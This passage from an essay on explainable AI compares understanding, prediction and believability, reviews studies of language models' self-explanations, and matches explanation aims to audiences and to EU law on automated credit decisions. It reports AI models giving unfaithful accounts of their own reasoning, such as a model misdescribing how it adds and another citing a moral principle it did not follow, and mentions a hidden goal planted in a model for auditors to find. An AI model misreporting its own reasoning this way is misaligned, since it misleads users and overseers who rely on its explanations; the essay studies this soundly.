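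The lender's rule allows the same reversal. If we know that Ana has an income of 45 thousand, has been a customer for two years and didn't get the loan, we can deduce that she has at least one late payment, but the refusal doesn't explain why she paid late. Hempel later firmly defended only half of the thesis, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. He left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, and the flagpole example is a strong reason to think that some could not.

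*Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* (Fast, 2019) recounts the physicist David Deutsch's thought experiment about an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment. Engineers could learn from such an oracle that their design would fail, but not why, or how to improve it. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, which we consult by doing experiments.

The engineers could ask the oracle about thousands of designs and look for a pattern, much as Ana could with trial applications. Accurate predictions can therefore help people reach understanding. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge describes physicists who compared their own variables with a machine learning model's decisions so that they could predict a signal from quantities they already understood. The model's predictions didn't produce this understanding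 by themselves. Boge also warns that such work has used well-understood test data and may be much harder with new data.

### A known rule with an unpredictable result

The other half of the thesis also has a problem. Suppose biologists know exactly how an insect population changes: if x is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, next year's share is 4x(1 − x). This rule is a textbook example of chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the result. The biologists' count gives x = 0.300, but the true value is 0.301.

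| Year | Forecast from the count | True population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

The biologists predict that the population will have almost disappeared after ten years, but it is actually at 62% of its maximum. A more careful count would only delay the failure, because the error roughly doubles each year on average. Yet they understand the system about as well as anyone could. They know that crowding causes a large population to crash the following year, and that if the 4 in the rule were a 2, the population would settle at half its maximum from almost any starting point.

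Michael Scriven objected to Hempel with a medical case. Paresis, a form of paralysis, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most people with untreated syphilis never get it. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by pointing to the syphilis, but could not have predicted that the patient would develop it. Hempel answered that the syphilis was only part of the explanation. That seems right, but partial explanations are common, and people often find them worth having.

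In each of these cases, understanding comes with some ability to predict. The biologists can forecast next year's population and say what would follow from a different rule. The doctor can predict that a patient who never catches syphilis will never develop paresis. Someone who understood the lender's rule perfectly could predict whether the next caller would get a loan, but only once they knew the caller's income. If understanding a system includes being able to answer what-if questions, it always allows some conditional predictions like this one, though forecasting what will actually happen may still be impossible because that also depends on the inputs and on how precisely anyone can measure them.

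Even if abilities are only evidence of understanding, the engineer who can no longer speak or type can presumably still work out in her head what would happen if the model lost its last-digit path. If she couldn't, it would be hard to say what she still understood.

### Belief on its own

Ana could accept the lender's first letter and still not know what would have changed the decision (understanding) or what to expect if she applied again (prediction).

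Success at the other aims doesn't guarantee belief either. Boge describes an informal poll at a conference, which asked people to choose between a human surgeon, with a 15% chance that the patient would die, and a robot, with a 2% chance. Nobody would know how the robot worked or be able to ask it anything. All but one chose the human. The operation was imaginary, and people were deciding whether to rely on a system, not whether to accept an explanation. Still, the poll suggests that a good record of predicted results may not persuade people when the system offers no reasons.

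A correct account of how a system works can also be unconvincing. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by estimating the total and looking up the last digit separately, but its explanation falsely described carrying the 1. Many people would probably have found the correct account less credible.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also be wrong about whether they have understood something. Rozenblit and Keil found this in experiments with everyday objects and in 2002 named it the "illusion of explanatory depth". In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) report that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to explain something or use what they knew. They also report that the illusion is stronger for knowledge of how things work than for facts such as the names of capitals, procedures such as baking, or the plots of films.

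One proposed reason is that people who can name the parts of a system mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Another is that people can tell whether they have named a capital city correctly, but find it much harder to tell whether their explanation of a complex system is complete. They also get little practice at giving such explanations.

Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people using explanations of AI. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website and saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the borrower's risk of default. Coloured cells showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's estimated risk by 7 percentage points. The AI combined 100 decision trees, so the effect of one fact could depend on the others.

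Forty people took part with a moderator watching by video, and 107 took part online on their own. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| Average rating after… | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| predicting the system's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
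| seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood more. But on eight questions about what the system would predict, the moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from random guessing. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

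Some of that drop is expected, since almost anyone who learns that they got five out of eight questions wrong will think less of their understanding. The fall from 4.60 to 3.95 in the moderated group is better evidence of an illusion, because these people had only written down what they thought they knew, and nobody had graded it. The online group's ratings hardly changed at that stage. People in that group had spent less time exploring the explanations (3.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.8), and Chromik and colleagues think they were relying more on quick impressions.

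The study shows that people felt they understood more, then did only slightly better than chance when tested on predicting the system. It doesn't show whether the explanations helped them predict it, because everyone who took the test had seen the explanations.

### Early tests of whether explanations help people predict

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared how well people predicted a model's behavior with and without explanations. They tested five kinds of explanation on models that classified text or tables of data. Only two clearly helped. LIME improved predictions for the tables, and a method that compared each case with a typical example improved predictions in counterfactual tests. People also rated the explanations, but their ratings didn't predict which explanations had helped them. A developer who chose the explanation method users liked best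 could therefore easily choose one that didn't help them predict the model's behavior.

A year later, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which describes experiments with 3,800 people who used a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the model seemed to use either few or many features of the apartment, and its calculation was either visible or hidden. People who saw the calculation of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who could see the calculation were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

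That last result is surprising, because catching errors is one of the main reasons people want to see inside a model. But following a calculation is a different task from judging whether its result is sensible. Someone can correctly add up the contributions of bedrooms and bathrooms without asking whether the apartment is so unusual that the formula no longer applies. In the lender's case, staff busy subtracting 10 points for each late payment might not notice that someone had typed an income of 4.5 thousand instead of 45 thousand.

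These studies used small models with a fixed set of outputs. Later research has mostly tested language models, which can write explanations of their own answers. Other language models have made many of the predictions in this research.

### Reading an explanation and predicting the next answer

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested these written explanations for what they call counterfactual simulatability. A person reads an explanation and uses it to infer how the model will answer a related question, or says that the explanation implies no answer. The researchers then compare the inferred answer with the model's actual one.

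In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. Its explanation was coherent and factually sound, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how the model would answer.

The researchers score explanations on precision and generality. *Precision* is the share of related questions on which the reader's expectation matches the model's answer, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so it is higher when they are more varied.

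Suppose a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly. The related questions are whether penguins, ostriches, swans and bats can fly. The explanation implies nothing about bats, so that question doesn't count. A reader expects "yes" for the other three, but the model answers "no" for penguins and ostriches and "yes" for swans, so precision is 1/3. All the model's answers are correct, so the low score reflects only the mismatch between its explanation and its behaviour.

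One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of different words in the two questions combined, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can swans fly?" share "fly" and contain three different words, so their similarity is 1/3. The other two pairs also have a similarity of 1/3, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. An explanation that also applied to questions about swimming and nesting would score higher.

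On yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77% and GPT-4's between 81% and 84%, based on human readers' judgments. Chen and colleagues consider this low because there were only two possible answers. They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, and found that plausibility was almost unrelated to precision (rank correlation 0.02). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.38, so the raters agreed to some extent about which explanations were convincing, but those explanations were no better for predicting the model's answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more useful for prediction.

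An explanation can have high precision and still contribute little, because a reader might have guessed just as well without it. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to longer answers by checking whether each item in an explanation turned up in later outputs. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. One explanation was that the summary should include the key event. Most readers would expect that of any news summary, so the high precision may partly reflect how predictable summaries are.

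Errors in splitting the explanations into items complicate the medical result. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo for this step, and human annotators found that it split 96% of the summary explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. Limpijankit and colleagues also ran a check in which the model was given its original explanation along with the new question, and precision reached 1.00. They take this to show that the low medical scores come from the model's behaviour and not from the method.

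### Where recent studies disagree

Comparing predictions with and without an explanation avoids this weakness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, they have gained 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, a normalised gain of 25%. Studies that make such comparisons have reached quite different results.

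| Study | Who made the predictions | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| *ALMANACS* (2023) | A language model | No method beat the control without explanations, on average across topics |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) | 28 people | Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% |
| The same study | Two language models | Average gains of about 30 points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger |
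| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) | Five language models | Gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% when normalised |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) | A language model | Gains of 18 to 24 points from chains of thought, and 3 to 4 from explanations written after the answer |

The results probably disagree partly because the papers used different kinds of questions. In *ALMANACS*, a benchmark covering twelve safety-related topics, the test questions differed by design from those that came with explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used pairs of cases that mostly differed in one or two facts, such as a patient's age, and an explanation is more likely to apply to a similar case. Even with these pairs, the normalised gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. The models also changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, which may account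 for some of the disagreement.

The result for people matters most, because people read most explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose by only two percentage points. A gain that small over 700 questions could well be due to chance, and accuracy did not rise for two of the seven types of question, though the paper describes the improvement as consistent. Explanations sometimes made predictions worse. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct guess.

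Language models gained far more from the same kind of explanation, but this may be misleading. Without explanations, the weaker model scored 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, worse than tossing a coin. It could also answer that it couldn't infer yes or no, so some of its improvement may have come from guessing more often rather than guessing better. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A study in which language models make all the predictions is therefore weak evidence about how much an explanation would help Ana.

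Results for chains of thought also differ between studies. Chen and colleagues found them no more useful than explanations written after the answer, and so did the study with 28 people. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by the same two researchers as that study, chains of thought were far more useful. A model answered two questions about the same passage, and some of its reasoning about the first revealed its answer to the second. In one case, the model had already noted that the passage never mentioned an "Office of Eastern Medicine", so it was easy to predict that the model wouldn't say when that office was founded. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole advantage, because chains of thought were the only explanations that consistently helped in training a smaller model to imitate the first one.

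The same experiment gives some evidence that fluent wording doesn't improve predictions. A fixed template that named the sentence that most influenced the model's answer improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. When another language model rewrote the same kind of evidence as smoother prose, predictions improved by only about 2 points.

Explanations may greatly improve predictions of a model's behaviour while revealing little about that particular model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain in prediction fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families showed smaller drops. These drops were consistent, and they are the evidence that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. But explanations from a model with no access to the first one's workings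 still provided at least 88% of the benefit. The predictors apparently learned mostly how a capable model would approach the problem, so this was largely prediction by analogy.

In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A reader who believed the stated principle would have made the wrong prediction and misunderstood the original choice.

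No explanation could have made the predictions perfect, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers calculated that a predictor who always knew its most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

### The six links

| From one aim to another | Case | Evidence | Does the link hold? |
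|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding to prediction | Insects that follow a known but chaotic rule | People predicted a simple, visible price model better | Yes for what-if questions, but not always for forecasts |
| Prediction to understanding | The barometer and the flagpole | Other models' explanations gave most of the gain in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | No, though predictions can help people look for causes |
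| Understanding to believability | Addition by two parallel paths | People didn't follow the visible price model more closely | No |
| Believability to understanding | Ana's letter | Ratings of understanding fell in the study by Chromik and colleagues | No |
| Prediction to believability | The robot surgeon | An informal poll about an imaginary operation | Probably not, but the evidence is weak |
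| Believability to prediction | Pork belly in Casablanca | Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision | No |

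## Which aim suits which audience

An explanation can succeed at one aim and fail at the others, so someone has to choose which aim it should serve. The lender's engineer, the clerk who answers the phone and Ana herself might all ask why the system refused her, but they would use the answer differently.

### Who asks, and who gains

*Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight motives for making a system transparent. A developer wants to debug or improve it. A user wants a sense of what it will do in unforeseen circumstances, or wants to know why it reached one decision so that they can challenge it. Society wants to know its strengths and limitations. An expert may need to trace what happened after a self-driving car crashes, and someone has to check that systems meet safety standards. The company that deploys the system may want users to feel comfortable enough to keep using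 it, or to do something profitable, such as clicking on a product that Amazon recommends.

Weller separates an explanation's audience from its beneficiary. He thinks explanations given for the first six motives are broadly good for society, as long as they are faithful. With the last two, the user receives the explanation but the deployer benefits. He worries that deployers might soothe users with empty reasons, like those in the copying-machine experiment. Faithfulness doesn't remove the problem, since a deployer can choose whichever of many faithful explanations suits it best.

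The line between the two groups is not entirely clear, because Weller's third motive also includes making society comfortable with a system. People may report the same comfort whether it comes from knowing where the system fails or from a friendly message. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to find out whether people would still feel comfortable after hearing bad news about the system.

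People who complain that an algorithm isn't "explainable" may also be objecting to different things. In *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017), written for the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten separates four complaints:

- confidentiality, when somebody knows how the decision was made but won't say;
- complexity, when nothing is secret but the algorithm is too complicated to grasp;
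- unreasonableness, when the workings are clear and the statistics support them, but the result makes no sense, as with a credit algorithm that considers the colour of people's socks;
- injustice, when people understand the workings and think they are wrong.

If the lender publishes its short rule, Ana can't complain of confidentiality or complexity. But she may still object that the system approves a six-year customer with four late payments and refuses her for one. She understands the rule but wants a justification, which none of the three aims provides. Felten points out that courts often conflate explanation with justification. A judge asked to explain a sentence will justify it from the law, and may sincerely believe that account even if a painful knee affected the decision.

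Felten also claims that complexity prevents people only from seeing the big picture, because anyone with access to an algorithm can find out what it would have done if someone's income had been $1,000 higher. One reader replied that some systems react erratically, so you can't infer the result for an extra $501 from the results for an extra $500, $1,000 and $1,500. Both points are right. Each what-if question has an answer, but collecting the answers doesn't amount to understanding if they follow no pattern that a person can learn.

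In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) matches questions to people's roles, using the example of a loan system much like the one that refused Ana. He takes the questions from David Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science. "What" questions are about which outputs the system gives for which inputs. "Why" questions are about what in the world makes those outputs appropriate, such as a real tendency of people with low incomes to miss repayments. "How" questions are about the steps between input and output, and "where" questions are about the hardware that carries them out. Zednik assigns "what" questions to the bank teller who types in the application, "why" questions to applicants, regulators and the staff who act on the score, and "how" and "where" questions mostly to developers.

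This works for most of the roles but not very well for Ana's. If she learned that people with late payments default more often, she would know why the lender counts late payments, but not that an income of 50 thousand would have got her the loan. In Zednik's scheme, the fact about income answers a "what" question. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) starts from purposes. It defines a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give them information that lets them draw the inferences they need for a particular purpose. This seems a better starting point, because Ana needs different information to appeal than to reapply next year, even though she is an applicant in both cases.

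### Developers and researchers

Developers need understanding because they want to know how a system produces its outputs and what to change when the outputs are wrong. Zednik describes a study by Hupkes and colleagues of neural networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could work out each bracket as it closes: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Or it could keep a running total from left to right and adjust the signs as it goes: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Both methods give −1, so developers can't tell from the answer which one the network uses. But just after reading the 3, the network should be storing −1 if it uses the first method and 6 if it uses the second. Hupkes and colleagues trained secondary networks to read off the stored value, and the results fitted the running total better.

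Developers who know the method still have to show that they can use the knowledge. In another of Zednik's examples, Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of churches and found the units responsible for trees. Switching those units off removed the trees without spoiling the pictures, and switching off the units behind unwanted textures cleaned up the images. Switching units off is a good test for developers because it shows whether a change inside the system has the effect they expected and few others.

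For developers, believability is a poor substitute for understanding. Weller mentions a classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies but might have been relying on snow in the background. A developer who accepted a convincing explanation based on the animals' faces could have released a system that failed on photos of huskies in snow. Prediction from a surrogate is more useful because it can reveal that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which part of the network to change.

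*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) found a similar division of needs in interviews with early adopters who build systems of several cooperating language models. Some saw transparency mainly as a tool for developers, who need to see what each agent is working on and what context it has. Another participant was concerned that users don't know what such a tool can and can't do. A list of the tool's limits would help users predict its behavior, but a developer looking for a fault would need the details about each agent.

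Researchers in other fields may need less explanation of a model than its developers do. Nyrup and Robinson discuss a model, built by Song and colleagues, that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. It is a weighted sum of nine inputs, some clinical, such as the patient's age, and others from brain scans. It was 88% accurate on patients whose data had not been used to build it, including some from a different hospital. A neuroscientist can see how much each input counts and compare this with earlier findings about the same brain areas. Nyrup and Robinson therefore consider the model highly explainable for research. Nobody fully knows why some of the inputs predict recovery, which gives researchers a reason to study them.

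### Operators and human overseers

Doctors who rely on the same model need a different kind of explanation, and their judgments can affect whether a patient is kept alive. The model correctly predicted recovery for seven of eight patients who later regained consciousness, although doctors had scored them below 7, the legal threshold at which a family could withdraw life support.

Suppose a doctor has to decide, without waiting for new tests, whether her hospital should adopt the model. She needs to know whether it will work as well on her patients. This is close to prediction by analogy, with the model's record in Beijing and Guangzhou as the source and its future record at her hospital as the target. But activity in one of the brain networks the model relies on also varies with childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants and experience of meditation, so the model may fail if her patients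 differ from the earlier ones in these respects. She could know all nine weights and still be unable to tell whether it will fail, because she would also need to know more about brains.

If her hospital does adopt the model, she will have to combine its predictions with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme associated with recovery. The model gives one patient a score of 18 and another a score of 13, but the test is negative for the first and positive for the second. Which patient should have priority for treatment depends partly on where the enzyme comes from. If it comes from the same brain activity that the model measures, the test adds little. If it comes from a separate process, the test could add a great deal. Nyrup and Robinson conclude that the model isn't fully explainable for adoption decisions or for clinical reasoning, even though it is about as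 simple as a medical model can be. They based this conclusion on their analysis of the case and didn't study any doctors.

Sendak and colleagues studied doctors and nurses using a system that detects sepsis. They found that clinicians weren't interested in an explanation of what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. Clinicians wanted to know what data the system used, how developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. Two specially trained nurses watched the system continuously and translated its outputs into actions for other staff. These nurses relied partly on their experience of working with the system, which no document could have given them.

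Overseers mostly need to predict when the system will be wrong. They succeed if they overrule its wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone. Explanations of individual outputs can help. Zednik gives the example of an inappropriately high risk score. If the operator can see which inputs influenced the score most, she may spot a date of birth entered in the wrong format, and she won't waste time on a misspelt surname that barely affected the score.

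An overseer given an explanation that aims only at believability may accept the system's mistakes. Showing her the full calculation can also make her miss mistakes. People who could see how a model priced apartments became worse at noticing its large errors.

### People subject to a decision

Ana asks what the lender's refusal depended on and what would have changed it, so she needs understanding of that one decision. She has it if she can answer what-if questions about her case and would notice a false reason. A prediction such as "people with your record rarely get loans here" might save her the trouble of reapplying, but it wouldn't help her discover that the bank had recorded her payment on the wrong day. If the lender gives her an explanation that is merely believable, she may never check for such an error.

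People affected by AI systems also have questions that go beyond any one decision. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, mainly job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Half considered an algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of finding work, developed for Austria's public employment agency but never used. The other half considered a wristband that detects when older people fall. Each participant imagined voting in a small referendum on whether to adopt the system, and could question a researcher for half an hour first.

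Participants asked 187 questions about the system's technical specifications, more than about any other subject. But they asked many of these only in the second half of the session, after the researcher gave them a list of questions collected from AI developers and designers. They also asked 89 questions about how people would use the system and 69 about its context. Counsellors, for example, asked how they could correct the algorithm, or whether they could still get to know a job-seeker through conversation. People who thought the system was risky tended to ask why anyone wanted to introduce it, while those who saw little risk tended to ask how it worked. With so few participants, that difference is only suggestive.

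Nine participants became more confident in their decision after the explanations, but only four felt that they understood the system better, and six felt they understood it less. "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," said one job-seeker. Realizing this could be progress, since people often overrate their understanding until they have to use it, but Schmude and colleagues didn't test what anyone had learned, so the study can't show whether it was. Some people may have become more confident because they learned facts relevant to their vote, such as what the agency hoped to achieve. Others may just have found it reassuring that someone answered their questions.

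None of the participants had received a decision from either system, so the study is better evidence about what people want to know before a system is introduced than about what Ana wants to know after being refused.

### Auditors and regulators

An auditor checks whether a system treats people as the law requires and whether the provider's account of it is true. In Zednik's example, she needs to find out whether a loan system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. To do that, she must understand how outputs depend on inputs across groups of applicants, and she should choose the test cases herself, as Bordt and colleagues advise.

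One way to test auditors would be to plant a violation in a system and see whether they find it, much as Lindsey's team looked for a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Another would be to check whether a second auditor with the same access reaches the same result. If an auditor wrongly accepts the lender's explanation because it sounds right, everyone who relies on the audit is misled too.

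Regulators don't always need explanations. Weller suggests that if self-driving cars pass safety tests like those for aircraft autopilots, and accidents are extremely rare, it may make sense to allow them without fully understanding how they work. Engineers might save more lives by working directly on safety than by trying to make the cars completely transparent. This argument is persuasive for approving a type of car, but a court can't learn from a low accident rate why one particular car hit someone. To find that out, investigators need stored data and a way to trace each step. If the car's computer no longer runs and they have to recover the data from its hardware, they may even need an answer to one of Zednik's "where" questions.

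### The public

Most people will never operate the lender's system, audit it or apply to it for a loan. They still have an interest in whether and for what purposes lenders should use such systems, and in who is responsible when something goes wrong. Few could investigate these questions themselves, so they have to accept much of what they hear. Believability is a reasonable aim for this audience, provided that the source is competent and would lose something by being wrong, and that someone independent has checked the account.

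One participant in the study by Schmude and colleagues began by asking whether the researcher would have voted for the system. Relying on someone else's opinion is a sensible way to save effort if that person is knowledgeable and neutral, but it could just as easily lead someone to trust a salesman.

An explanation for the public succeeds if people's acceptance depends on the evidence, so that bad news, such as an audit finding serious faults, would lower their acceptance. High trust alone doesn't show that an explanation has succeeded. Weller cites experiments by Levine and Schweitzer in which well-meant lies increased people's trust. He also suggests testing an explanation's clarity by asking someone who has heard it to explain it to a newcomer, then testing the newcomer. This test suits public explanations because most people hear them second-hand.

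Releasing everything isn't a good substitute either. Weller mentions that Bulgaria passed a law requiring many kinds of government software to be open source. But a machine learning system consists of data as well as code, and one without the other may reveal little.

| Audience | Question | Aim that answers it | Test of success | Harm if another aim replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | How does the system produce this output, and what should we change? | Understanding | A change to a part has the expected effect | A convincing story leaves the fault in place |
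| Operators and human overseers | When will the system be wrong? | Prediction, including by analogy with earlier uses | They overrule wrong outputs and keep right ones | Believability leads to overreliance, and too much detail hides errors |
| People subject to a decision | What did my result depend on, and what would have changed it? | Understanding of one decision | They can answer what-if questions about their case and spot a false reason | They give up a justified complaint |
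| Auditors and regulators | Does the system treat people lawfully, and is the provider's account true? | Understanding of how outputs depend on inputs | They find planted violations, and a second auditor agrees | Everyone who trusts the audit is misled |
| The public | Should anyone use this system, and who is responsible for it? | Believability, with independent checks | Acceptance falls when a check goes badly | Reassurance replaces scrutiny, or nobody can use the detail |

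The table gives each audience's main aim, but one person can belong to several audiences. A doctor who helps develop the consciousness model, uses it on her patients and later reviews a complaint about it will need a different explanation in each role.

### A refused telephone contract

European data protection law treats a person in Ana's position much as the table does. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the courts call CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

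An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not told CK enough, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again, and that court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the firm had to disclose. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the main purpose of the right to this information is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. The firm therefore has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that CK can tell which of her personal data it used. It has to do this even if its system is complicated.

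An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula behind her score and the value the firm had given her for each factor. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check the information. The CJEU decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), puts this more broadly, referring to "the mere communication of an algorithm". The lender's rule in Ana's case is also an algorithm, but it takes only two sentences of plain English, so the court's reasoning gives no grounds for rejecting it.

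The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might consider it sufficient for the firm to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, but it did not require such information in every case. The suggestion fits the aim of understanding much better than the other two aims. It also seems to go further than Zednik expected in 2019, when he read the GDPR as perhaps entitling applicants to know which factors counted but not how the system calculated the outcome.

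The lender could still mention Ana's income and leave out her late payment. Its duty to make clear which personal data it used should limit this, because the explanation would have to include her payment record. She could then check whether the record was correct, which is a separate right under the GDPR.

CK would find it harder to check the explanation itself. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to verify it, and the CJEU included no such requirement in its answer. But if the firm's real assessment differed from the score it sent her, as the Austrian court suspected, the firm must explain the difference.

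Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that in such cases the company must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled out laws like Austria's, which generally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This deals sensibly with Felten's complaint about confidentiality, because a company can keep its method from competitors but can't decide alone what its customers may know.

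However, the right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU decided in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. That ruling covers CK. But if an employee of the lender reviewed every refusal and didn't rely much on the score, Ana might lose this right to an explanation.

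The EU's AI Act partly fills the gap and distinguishes more audiences. Article 86 covers decisions that people base on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This implies only a weak form of understanding, because an explanation could list "your late payment" as a main element and still leave Ana unable to say what would have happened if she had paid on time.

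Two other articles of the Act will affect the people who use high-risk systems, once the duties for such systems apply. Article 13 will require providers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and limitations. Article 14 will require that human overseers can recognise the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Both articles imply the aim of prediction more than understanding, because someone can know when to distrust an output without knowing how the system calculated it.

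### Telling the public less

A company could use the idea that explanations should fit their audiences as an excuse to tell the public very little. Nyrup and Robinson face a similar problem. Suppose a system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the patient's relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the explanation only had to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, an account of the stars' positions would count as a good one. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but say that relatives usually need a true account as well, and that offering only a comforting story is paternalistic and possibly manipulative. They allow that a meaningful story might matter more than accuracy to someone who is dying.

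Their answer rightly makes the dispute about which purpose an explanation should serve. But the company giving the explanation often chooses that purpose, and its customers may not know there was a choice.

A more respectable reason for telling people less is that they can change their behaviour to get a better decision. One reader of Felten's post imagined what would happen if banks revealed that people in green socks were more likely to repay their loans. Everyone would wear green socks to the bank, and the colour would no longer predict repayment. Another reader, Tom Dietterich, suggested basing important decisions on the real causes of default, which people can't evade by changing what they wear. If the lender reveals that late payments count, some customers will try to pay on time, which is what the lender wants.

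Weller gives an example in which true information makes everyone worse off. Six drivers are travelling to the same place by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, and a wide stretch, which takes 50 minutes plus one minute per car. Three drivers take each route, so every journey takes 10 × 3 + 50 + 3 = 83 minutes. Then they all learn of a link road, taking 10 minutes plus one per car, that lets them use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. Two drivers end up using it, so each narrow stretch carries four cars and each wide stretch two. Every journey now takes 92 minutes, whether by an old route (10 × 4 + 50 + 2) or by the link road (40 + 12 + 40), and nobody can save time by switching.

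The example shows that more openness isn't always better, but it does little to justify secrecy about loans. The drivers lose time because they get in one another's way, but no other applicant suffers if Ana learns why the lender refused her.

A better defence of short public explanations is that they can be acceptable if an independent checker can compare them with the full account. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets does something like this in individual cases. The checker should ask whether people who relied on the short version would make mistakes. If the lender announced that "each late payment takes 10 points off your score", a checker who had the full rule would notice that this is false for customers of more than five years, and could make the lender add a few words to correct it.

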